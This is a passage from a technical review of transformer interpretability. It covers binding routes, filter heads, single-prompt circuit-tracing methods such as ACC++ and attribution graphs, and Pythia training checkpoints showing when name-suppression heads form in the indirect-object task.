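A model that reads from left to right sometimes needs the reflexive route. In "Ruth owns a cat", "cat" comes after "Ruth", so attention can't carry information about the cat back to the position of "Ruth", where a later search could find it. The model can instead collect a pointer to "Ruth" at the word "cat" and use it later to answer "Who owns a cat?"

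To separate the three, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which each route leads to a different answer. A pair of this kind might look as follows:

| Prompt | Pairs, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ruth–cat, Omar–dog, Lena–fish, Paul–bird | What does Paul own? |
| Other | Omar–cat, Ruth–fish, Lena–dog, Paul–bird | What does Ruth own? |

They ran the model on the other prompt, saved the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. If the inserted activation encodes "second pair", the model answers "dog". If it encodes "the pair with Ruth", the model answers "cat". If it is a pointer to "fish", the model answers "fish". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "bird".

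With 20 groups, the positional route controlled the answer when the patched position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and most of the rest followed the reflexive or the lexical route. The models relied mainly on the reflexive route if the answer came first in its group and mainly on the lexical route if it came last.

Some answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the patched position, which suggests that the positional signal was still there but too imprecise to select a single group.

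### How precise the positional signal is

Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressed this as a formula for the score of the item in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the *w*'s are weights fitted to the model's behavior. The lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of a single item. The positional signal is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ that also raises the scores of neighboring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position.

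With a width of 0.5, the curve's height one group away from the center is about 14% of its peak, so the signal clearly favors one group. With a width of 3, it is about 95%, so the signal hardly distinguishes neighboring groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted width was small at the start, grew in the middle and narrowed towards the end.

The score for fit is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The full formula averaged 0.95 on Gemma 2 2B. A version in which the model uses only an exact position averaged 0.44, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all groups (0.50). Keeping all three signals but making the positional one exact gave 0.85, so the blur is part of the model's behavior. The formula predicts averages over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so it could miss variation between individual prompts.

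They also placed filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. As the text grew, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became too diffuse to be much use for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

These results resemble the maps from GPT-2 small. In both cases a position in the list determines the answer, the two ends are easy to select, and positions in the middle are hard to tell apart. But the inhibition channel turns attention away from items, whereas the positional signal in *Mixing Mechanisms* turns attention towards one. No one has shown that the two signals use similar directions or heads.

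The Laundry List also removes the help that larger models get from the other two routes, because its prompt has no question word bound to the answer and nothing that points to the missing object. A model could still avoid the repeated objects by using their identity, as the weaker token signal in IOI does, but the prompt gives it no cue for the lexical route as Gur-Arieh and colleagues define it.

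### Finding an item by its meaning

A model may not need a positional index if it can recognize the right item by its properties. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-70B with questions such as which item in a list is a fruit. They found attention heads in the middle layers, which they call filter heads, whose queries at the end of the prompt encode the condition an item must meet.

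For example, head 35.19 attends to the fruit in a list when the prompt asks for a fruit. The researchers saved the head's query and inserted it into a prompt with different items and a question about vehicles. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

Patching one head rarely changed the model's answer, because other filter heads and backup heads counteracted the change. So the researchers trained a mask to select a small set of heads whose queries, patched together, made the model choose the item that the inserted condition described. They then counted how often this worked on 512 prompts that the model had originally answered correctly. Heads selected on object categories also worked for some other conditions:

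| Condition | Share of prompts where the model chose the intended item |
|---|---|
| Object category | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The success rate stayed close to 80% with seven wrong items in the list. Position has little effect on these heads. The queries were taken before the rotary embedding added position information, and averaging over prompts with the item in different places slightly improved the results.

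When a question is about meaning, a large model can avoid the crowding that affects a positional index, since each item's own key shows whether it meets the condition. But the Laundry List condition, "on the first list but not the second", depends on the rest of the prompt, so a key that describes the object's meaning isn't enough. The failure on rhymes also suggests that the heads found with object categories don't handle every kind of condition.

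Sen Sharma and colleagues found a second strategy when the question came before the list. The model checked each item as it processed it and stored a mark on the ones that matched, so patching the filter heads' queries had little effect. The Laundry List prompts rule out this strategy for the first list, because the model processes "banana" there before the second list appears and can't later change what it stored. The information about repetition has to be stored on the second list's tokens and reach the last position through heads such as the inhibition heads.

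The task should be easier if the prompt gives the shorter list first. The model could then mark each object in the full list as new or repeated as it processes that list, and a mover head could attend to the one marked as new. Comparing the two orders would show how much of the difficulty comes from having to combine many signals at the last position. Merullo and colleagues used only prompts with the full list first.

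### Detecting what is missing from a text

*AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* (June 2025) is a benchmark for detecting missing material. The conclusion in its title applies to the models of its time and should not count as evidence about the best current ones, since several generations of models have come out since then.

The difficulty is consistent with how attention works, since a head can only attend to tokens that are present, and a missing item leaves no token where it should have been. In the Laundry List, the object does appear in the first list, so a head can attend to it there, but only if an earlier computation has established that the second list lacks it. GPT-2 small seems to pick out the missing item indirectly, by turning attention away from each item that appears in the second list.

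A benchmark score can't show whether a larger model does the same, because the model could compare two texts piece by piece or write out its comparison before answering. Either approach would replace one prediction over many items with a series of simpler ones. GPT-2 small had to answer the Laundry List with its next word. To find out whether large models have a counterpart to the inhibition channel, researchers would have to test them under the same condition, then look for the components that carry the positions of the repeated items.

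## Single-prompt tracing: following signals through one run of the model

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts, and averages don't show why a head attended to a particular word in a particular sentence. Path patching can show this for a single prompt, but the researcher has to write a second prompt that differs in the right way and run the model again for every route. Several methods published since 2024 need only one ordinary run. They split a head's attention score into pieces, identify the earlier components that wrote the important pieces, and then do the same for those components.

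### Splitting an attention score into a few terms

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least a little along the directions that any later head reads. This makes the obvious first step in tracing, checking which earlier heads wrote something that a later head reads, nearly useless in that model.

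They narrowed the search by splitting the later head's score into 64 terms, one for each component of its QK matrix. Usually a few terms are large and positive, and the rest mostly cancel out. Franco and colleagues later used the same split to test whether singular vectors match features.

To separate the two, the researchers discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. Suppose the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −2, which add up to a score of 15. The last four add up to zero, so the researchers drop these and keep 9 and 6, which still add up to 15.

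On 256 IOI prompts, when a head gave most of its attention to one token, the rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The results were similar on the opening words of 256 unrelated texts, so the pattern is not limited to IOI.

The number of components each head used fits its function. Inhibition head 8.6 used the same six or so components across prompts. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that must compare two tokens in every respect to tell whether they are identical. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one. This is consistent with the earlier failure to find a narrow channel from head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, because the single component determines where head 4.11 attends, while the missing channel concerned what it writes.

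### From one head to a trace

Franco and Crovella then looked for the heads that wrote along the directions the rule kept. They projected the output of every earlier head onto those directions and selected the smallest group of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total. If one of these heads gave more than half of its attention to a single token, they repeated the procedure from that head.

With all 64 directions, many heads seemed to contribute to the query of mover head 9.9 at the end of the prompt. With only the directions that the filter kept, inhibition head 8.6 stood out, and inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible.

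A trace that started from the three main mover heads broadly matched the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. After the researchers restricted the trace to the most frequent links, it included 69% of the heads in that circuit, and 52% of the heads in the trace were from the circuit. Some of the extra heads may be real discoveries. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb ("gave" in the usual example) and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6. The trace also includes the early heads that write the features a mover head uses to recognize IO, a part of the pathway that Wang and colleagues had not traced.

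To test individual links, the researchers subtracted the traced signal from the residual stream. Almost every link they tested mattered. The logit difference fell when they removed the signal and rose when they added a second copy. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects because the edits were very small. The residual vectors before and after an edit at a single later head generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

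The method ignores the MLPs, however, and its cutoffs are rules of thumb. It also works on scores before the softmax, so a signal that raises every token's score by the same amount looks important even though it doesn't change attention.

### Asking what would stop the attention

In their 2025 paper on attention-causal communication (ACC), Franco and Crovella trace why a head attended to a token. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

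Softmax makes this hard to calculate, because its output is not a simple sum. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replace it with a linear measure called relative attention, which is the chosen token's score minus the average score of the others:

$$r_{ij} = \text{score}_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m\neq j}\text{score}_{im}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens that the head can attend to from position *i*. If a token receives more than an equal share of the attention (1/*n*), its relative attention must be positive. Removing enough signals to bring relative attention down to zero therefore guarantees that the token gets no more than an equal share. Because relative attention is linear, the researchers can divide it exactly among the singular components, and then among the earlier parts of the model that wrote along them.

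The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 5 and −10. The first has a relative attention of 3 − (−2.5) = 5.5, but softmax gives it only 12% of the attention because the second token scores higher. A signal can therefore greatly increase a token's relative attention without making the head attend to it, and such signals clutter the trace.

An attention head with no useful role on a prompt usually puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Franco and Crovella also found "control signals" responsible for this behavior on IOI prompts. These signals are on the token receiving the attention in GPT-2 and on the attending token in Gemma-2 2B.

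### The ACC++ procedure

ACC chose its directions and its writers separately, so its signals had more dimensions than necessary. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fixed this in a method they call ACC++, which also measures attention after the softmax. In the usual example, a researcher who wants to know why mover head 9.9 attended from the final "to" to "Mary" would proceed as follows:

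1. Choose the head and the pair of tokens.
2. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all the earlier components. In GPT-2 small, nine layers come before head 9.9, each with 12 heads and an MLP, and the token's own embedding is a further term.
3. Project each of these outputs onto each of the 64 query directions of the head's QK matrix. This gives about 7,500 candidate signals, each with one writer and one direction.
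4. Rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention on "Mary".
5. Remove them in that order, recalculating the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.
6. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue upstream until none are left.

The same steps apply to the keys, except that each removal is made at every token the head could attend to, because those tokens compete for its attention. Tracing a full circuit starts from the components that directly affect the score of the correct answer.

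The ranking uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a result among its causes. The calculation scales all the attention scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way. For attention to token *j*, candidate *c* receives

$$\text{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_m p_m(t)\,c_m\Big)\,dt$$

where $c_m$ is what the candidate adds to the score of token *m*, and $p_m(t)$ is the attention on token *m* when the scores have reached a fraction *t* of their full size. The bracket measures how much the candidate raises the chosen token compared with the average token.

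Suppose head 9.9 chooses only between "Mary" and "John", and there are only two candidate signals. One adds 3 to the scores of both names, and the other subtracts 3 from the score of "John". The final scores are 3 and 0, so "Mary" gets 0.95 of the attention. The first signal receives no credit because it raises both names equally. The second receives 0.45, the whole rise from an even split to 0.95. The ranking can therefore identify an inhibition signal that never changes the score of "Mary".

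The threshold is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of available tokens. The researchers set *k* between 1.5 and 2.5, which separated nearly uniform attention weights from concentrated ones in their models. In the usual example, the final "to" is the 14th token, so with *k* = 2.5 the procedure stops once the attention on "Mary" falls below 0.18, compared with 0.07 for an equal share. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

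If three heads write the same signal, ablating one of them may have little effect, but removing candidates until the attention fails will tend to list all three. Other heads can't compensate for the removals, because the calculation changes only one head's attention and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. For the same reason, it can't show how the whole model would have responded. The list may not be the smallest possible, because the candidates are ranked only once, at the start.

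ACC++ explains where a head attends, but it doesn't trace the content the head moves through its values. This matters for suppression because path patching showed that duplicate-token and induction heads influence the inhibition heads' values. The trace can include those heads only if they also affect where the inhibition heads attend. The trace also stops at MLPs, so it can identify an MLP as the writer of a signal but not what made the MLP write it.

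### One QK matrix per head in rotary models

Because the QK matrix in rotary models such as Pythia and Gemma changes with the distance between tokens, the original ACC method used a separate matrix for each position. ACC++ moves the rotation out of the matrix and applies it to the token vectors:

$$\hat{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{x}_j = W_K^{+} R_j W_K\, x_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the rotation for position *i*, and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_Q$, which turns a query back into a stream vector that would produce it. The formula compresses the token's vector into a query, rotates the query, and expands the result into a stream vector again. When the head multiplies this new vector by $W_Q$, it gets exactly the rotated query that the model uses. The same holds for the key, so the score is

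$$\hat{x}_i^T\,(W_Q^T W_K)\,\hat{x}_j$$

with the same matrix for every pair of positions. One singular value decomposition per head is then enough. A similar step handles the bias terms in GPT-2 by adding a constant vector to each token.

The method works only if the output dimensions of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are linearly independent, because otherwise the pseudo-inverse can't recover the query. The researchers found that this holds for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. In rotary models, the formula still requires an actual prompt because the rotation depends on the tokens' positions. It therefore doesn't provide the weights-only composition scores that Merullo and colleagues could not compute for these models.

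### Smaller circuits

On the same IOI prompts, ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than ACC. The table gives averages per prompt:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The circuits shrank most in Gemma-2 2B, where 97% of the edges disappeared. On a pronoun task, the average circuit in that model went from 121 nodes to 8. A node is a component working on particular tokens, so the same head can appear several times. Most of the remaining signals used a single direction.

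The smaller circuits matched the published reference circuits about as well as the larger ones, which suggests that much of what ACC included was unnecessary. This comparison tests only agreement with the reference circuits, which depend on the methods and thresholds used to find them. The researchers also have some independent evidence, because removing or strengthening the ACC++ signals changed performance on IOI much more than doing the same to random signals.

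### Describing the signals in words

A one-dimensional signal is easier to interpret than a mixture of many. Franco and colleagues collected the signals from 100 IOI prompts per model, about 51,000 in all, and automated describing them. For each signal, they searched 10,000 ordinary texts for the pairs of tokens that activated it most strongly. One language model wrote a short description from the top 40 examples. A second model was then given 20 of those examples mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description.

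A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its top examples significantly more often than the random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The researchers acknowledge that this is a low bar, because it shows only that a description beats chance. Median accuracy was 0.70 in GPT-2 small and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train specifically to find separate concepts, scored 0.76 in earlier work. At the median scores for GPT-2 small, the judge would accept about 17 of the 20 top examples but also about 8 of the 20 random ones, so many descriptions are probably too broad.

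### Different circuits for the same task

Because ACC++ gives a circuit for each prompt, researchers can check whether a model solves a task the same way on every prompt. Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, half with IO as the first name and half with the repeated name first, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges, each labeled with the directions it uses. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of all their distinct labeled edges that appeared in only one of them. For example, two circuits with 150 labeled edges each, 100 of them shared, would be at a distance of 0.5.

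The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clean groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M they grouped by the wording of the sentence, and in Gemma-2 2B neither factor separated them cleanly. The groups were clearest when the comparison included signal directions and less clear when it included only which heads took part, so much of the variation lies in what the heads send each other.

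The researchers compared a typical circuit from each of the two GPT-2 groups. Mover head 9.9 appeared in both, but the summed signals into its query had a negative cosine similarity between the two circuits. This roughly fits the intervention experiments, in which Merullo and colleagues found that an inhibition component takes opposite signs depending on which name comes first. The sign change alone can't explain the two groups, because the distance measure records which directions a circuit uses and ignores their sign.

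In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair. Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In ordinary text, head 8.6's signal is strong in places such as the "2" of "arr2" after "arr1" in computer code. This fits the earlier evidence that the inhibition heads carry a position in a list rather than the name itself.

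When IO comes first, it can't be the second item of the pair. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the signals that help head 9.9 find "Justin" have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token", so it's hard to tell whether GPT-2 small uses a separate mechanism here. This part of the study is a hypothesis to test, because the researchers chose one representative prompt per group and used language models to write the descriptions and help select the most important paths.

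In Pythia-160M, differences between templates can have simple causes. Prompts about people "commuting to" a place contain the word "to" twice. In the example the researchers examined, head 4.5 marked the second "to" as the one that comes before a noun phrase, a step the corresponding prompt with "working at" did not need.

### The same heads in four languages

The researchers repeated the experiment with 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Their main model was the multilingual mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLPs appeared in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits in mGPT grouped by which name came first and then by language within those groups, while the circuits in Gemma-2 2B grouped only by language.

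More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Across the six language pairs, the average distance between circuits in mGPT correlated with standard measures of syntactic difference (r = 0.83) and family relationship (r = 0.88). Gemma-2 2B gave similar values. With only six pairs, these correlations are suggestive at best. In Gemma-2 2B, circuit distance did not correlate significantly with the other four measures the researchers tried, such as geographic distance.

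Wording may explain part of the language effect. The translations differ in length and word order, and the circuits in Pythia-160M differed even between English phrasings of the same thing.

The result differs in emphasis from an earlier study of a larger model. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* summarizes Anthropic's finding that the same prompt in three languages led to similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two findings are compatible because a model can share most of its steps across languages while carrying some language-specific information between those steps. The studies also used different tasks and definitions of a circuit.

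### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced single prompts with a different method, attribution graphs, which describe the model's computation in terms of learned features instead of singular vectors. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, using an 18-layer language model.

To find such features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

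Researchers traced single prompts by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder and holding the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, so they could calculate it exactly and draw it as an edge in a graph. The graph runs from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the scores of possible next words. It also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

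The main drawback is that someone has to train a transcoder for each model. The transcoder is also only an approximation. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, even the largest transcoder matched the original model's top prediction on only 50% of prompts.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for building attribution graphs on popular open-weight models. The library requires pre-trained transcoders. It also lets researchers set a feature to a chosen value and observe how the output changes.

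Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph has no edge for an inhibition head's effect on a mover head's attention. On an IOI prompt, the graph could show that information about "Mary" reached the end of the sentence, but not why the mover heads attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

### Adding attention to the graphs

Anthropic's researchers ran into the same problem in simple cases. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which showed that the model copied the word but not why it attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain this.

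Their approach resembles the sparse decomposition of Franco and Crovella, with learned features in place of singular vectors. They write the residual stream at each token as a sum of features and multiply out the attention score:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\,g_b\,\big(d_a^T W_{QK}\,d_b\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_a$ is the strength of feature *a* at the attending token, $g_b$ is the strength of feature *b* at the attended token, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are their directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The researchers sort the terms by size and call the list "QK attributions".

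A researcher also has to know which heads carried a given edge. A transcoder feature can influence another many layers later, and the number of possible routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can go through any head or stay in the residual stream, so it has 13 options at each layer and about 371,000 possible routes across five layers.

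Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. Each path along an edge then passes through at most one head, so the researchers can calculate each head's share. But effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the prompt being traced.

In the example with Aunt Sally, the important heads attended to "Sally" because it was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

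Getting this effect required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of all the other heads was held fixed. Other heads apparently start attending to the word when the changed heads stop, a form of self-repair like that in GPT-2 small.

A second example shows that heads can respond to a mismatch. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the right color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

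### What the methods need and what they miss

Each method fills some gaps in the others:

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | the model's weights, one run and a threshold | the content that heads move, and why MLPs write what they do |
| Attribution graphs with transcoders | a trained transcoder for the model | why heads attend where they do |
| Attribution graphs with QK attributions | a sparse autoencoder for every layer | competition between tokens for attention |

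The last gap matters most for suppression. Kamath and colleagues explain a head's score for one token at a time, but a head may attend to "Mary" mainly because something lowered the score for "John". That cause would appear as a negative term in the list for "John", and a researcher would have to think to look there because the head hardly attends to that word. Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find such effects. ACC++ handles this case better because its ranking includes the competing tokens.

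Errors in the learned features are also a problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, some heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. The researchers could not fully determine how the model computes this feature, because error nodes obscured the information arriving from other tokens. ACC++ avoids error nodes by splitting the model's actual activations, but at least a third of its signals had no description that did better than chance.

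The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Tracing one IOI prompt with ACC++ takes 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, and about a minute on one GPU for Gemma-2 2B. Describing the signals is much slower, taking about five days on four GPUs for the three models together. Methods based on learned features need training that takes a lot of computation before the first trace, but the same features can then be reused for any prompt.

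## Training checkpoints: when inhibition is learned

All the methods so far study a model after training. A finished model contains heads that copy names and heads that prevent copying, but it doesn't show which came first. Researchers can find out from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The Pythia models are useful because each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

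### A period of preferring the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin ran the IOI task on checkpoints of three Pythia models. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which IO scores higher than the repeated name, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below it to a low point they call the floor, and then rose to almost 100%.

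| Model | Step of the floor | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference at the floor | Logit difference at step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | +3.093 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | +3.226 |

General language ability kept improving over the same period, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. On a fixed sample of text from Pythia's training corpus, the loss of the 160M model fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

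However, the floor reflects a preference between two unlikely words, and the model rarely outputs the wrong name there. Pythia-160M gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and its top prediction is neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

The same preference appeared in nine other training runs of the 160M model, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, with lows between 14.7% and 36.3%. The effect was even stronger on 34 hand-written sentences with varied grammar, where Pythia-160M preferred the right name only 2.9% of the time.

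### Disturbing the second mention

In a finished model, the inhibition heads depend on information at S2. To test whether this was already true at the floor, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M with the residual stream from a prompt that had a different name in that position, such as "Alice gave a drink to". In a second version, they used a random vector of the same length, which introduces no name.

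| Logit difference | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| S2 replaced from another prompt | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| S2 replaced with a random vector | +0.167 | −0.336 |

At step 2,000, the model does better without the information at S2, but by the end of training its preference for the right name depends on that information. The two replacements have almost the same effect, so the change comes from losing what was at S2, not from adding another name. The random replacement often had large effects at S1, IO and the token after S1, but none changed sign during training.

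Replacing the whole vector can't show which information at S2 was harmful. One candidate is the information that the name is a repeat. At the floor, a direction in the stream at S2 separated repeated from unrepeated names, but removing it lowered accuracy, from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting. The early model thus already has some information about repetition, and that direction does not cause the errors.

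### The heads that promote the repeated name

The researchers next looked for heads that push the early model towards the wrong name. They replaced heads one at a time and selected those whose replacement raised both the probability of IO and its lead over two other names, the repeated name and one that wasn't in the prompt. This left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M. They fixed the list before running the main test.

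A simple test would replace these heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt, but that prompt has names of its own. The model might improve only because the patch introduces a new competitor to the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this with a control-mean replacement:

1. Collect prompts of the same type in which no name repeats, with many different names in both orders.
2. Average each selected head's output at END over these prompts, which gives one fixed vector per head.
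3. Run the model on new IOI prompts, with different names and sentence templates, and use the fixed vectors in place of the heads' own outputs.

The average isn't tied to any one name, so an improvement must come from removing what the heads wrote about the current prompt. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in Pythia-160M, 0.285 in Pythia-410M and 0.381 in Pythia-1B. In the 160M model, that is about enough to cancel the preference for the wrong name. In the 410M model it is less than half of what would be needed, so other components must contribute there. (The comparison is rough because the prompts differ from those behind the floor figures.)

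These results show that the heads are harmful, but they don't show that the heads copy. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at S1 with values from a prompt that had another name there. In Pythia-160M, the repeated name's score fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's score rose by 2.26. The heads therefore carry the identity of the name they attend to.

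The choice of heads also matters. The researchers built 200 comparison sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. None of these sets improved the logit difference of Pythia-160M by more than 0.056, while the selected heads improved it by 1.092 on the same prompts. The result was much less clear in a 160M model that the researchers trained themselves, because the best comparison set did almost as well as the selected heads.

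### When the suppressing head becomes active

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the head that most suppresses the repeated name in each fully trained model. They replaced each head's output with its average and chose the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This was head 8.9 in Pythia-160M, 12.12 in Pythia-410M and 11.0 in Pythia-1B. They then traced that head back through earlier checkpoints.

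The table shows how much head 8.9 attends from END to S2, and how far its output points along the repeated name's output direction. A negative number for the second measurement means the head lowers that name's score.

| Step | Attention to S2 | Output along the repeated name's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
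| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head does almost nothing at the floor, and 1,000 steps later it gives most of its attention to S2. The attention of the head in Pythia-410M rose from 0.062 to 0.722 over the same interval, but fell to 0.336 by the end of training. For Pythia-1B, the researchers compared only the floor with the final model.

Replacing head 8.9 in the finished 160M model lowers the logit difference by 2.66, but accuracy remains at 78%, so other components must also support the right answer. Tracking one head back through the training checkpoints can't rule out that a different head had the same function earlier and later lost it.

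The researchers addressed this partly by comparing a group of copying heads with a group of suppressing heads under the same intervention. They used their own 160M model, which has checkpoints every 50 steps around the floor. The copying group was reliably harmful from step 1,800, and the suppressing group was reliably helpful from step 6,000.

### Transplanting the finished head

The growth of head 8.9 coincides with the model's recovery but might not cause it. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the floor. Everything else in the early model stayed as it was, and the head computed its output from the early model's own residual stream. They measured how much of the total improvement during training this recovered:

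$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{transplant}} - \text{LD}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{final}} - \text{LD}_{\text{floor}}}$$

In Pythia-160M, the transplant raised the logit difference (LD) from −0.753 to +0.849, a gain of 1.602, or 35% of the possible 4.543.

| Model | Logit difference after transplant | Accuracy after transplant | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | +0.849 | 68.7% | 35.3% |
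| Pythia-410M | +1.876 | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | +0.984 | 81.0% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once recovered between −4.7% and 10.7%, so importing trained weights does not by itself help much. Scaling up the early head's output didn't work either. With that output multiplied by 16, the 160M model still had a logit difference of −0.535. Between the floor and the end of training, the head learns a different computation rather than a stronger version of the one it already had.

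A transplanted head can only use what earlier layers have already written in directions that its final weights read. Those directions must therefore be at least partly in place by step 1,000 or 2,000, before the head learns to use them. This fits the finding that the residual stream at S2 already separates repeated names from new ones at the floor.

The rest of the improvement depends partly on heads that promote the right name. In Pythia-410M, transplanting the eight strongest of these heads along with the suppressing head raised the recovered share of the improvement to 88.1%.

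### The inhibition component of Pythia-160M

*Talking Heads* had already examined inhibition during training in one of these models, Pythia-160M, where component 6.6.2 carries most of the signal from inhibition head 6.6 to mover head 9.5. Merullo and colleagues found that, as in GPT-2 small, the sign of the activation along this component depends on whether the first or second name is the one to avoid.

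The researchers followed component 6.6.2 through training using pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the names. They projected each checkpoint's activations onto the final model's 6.6.2 and checked whether the two prompts in a pair fell on opposite sides, a measure they call separability. Because the measure always uses the final direction, a low value at an early checkpoint could mean either that the model had no such signal or that it kept the signal in another direction.

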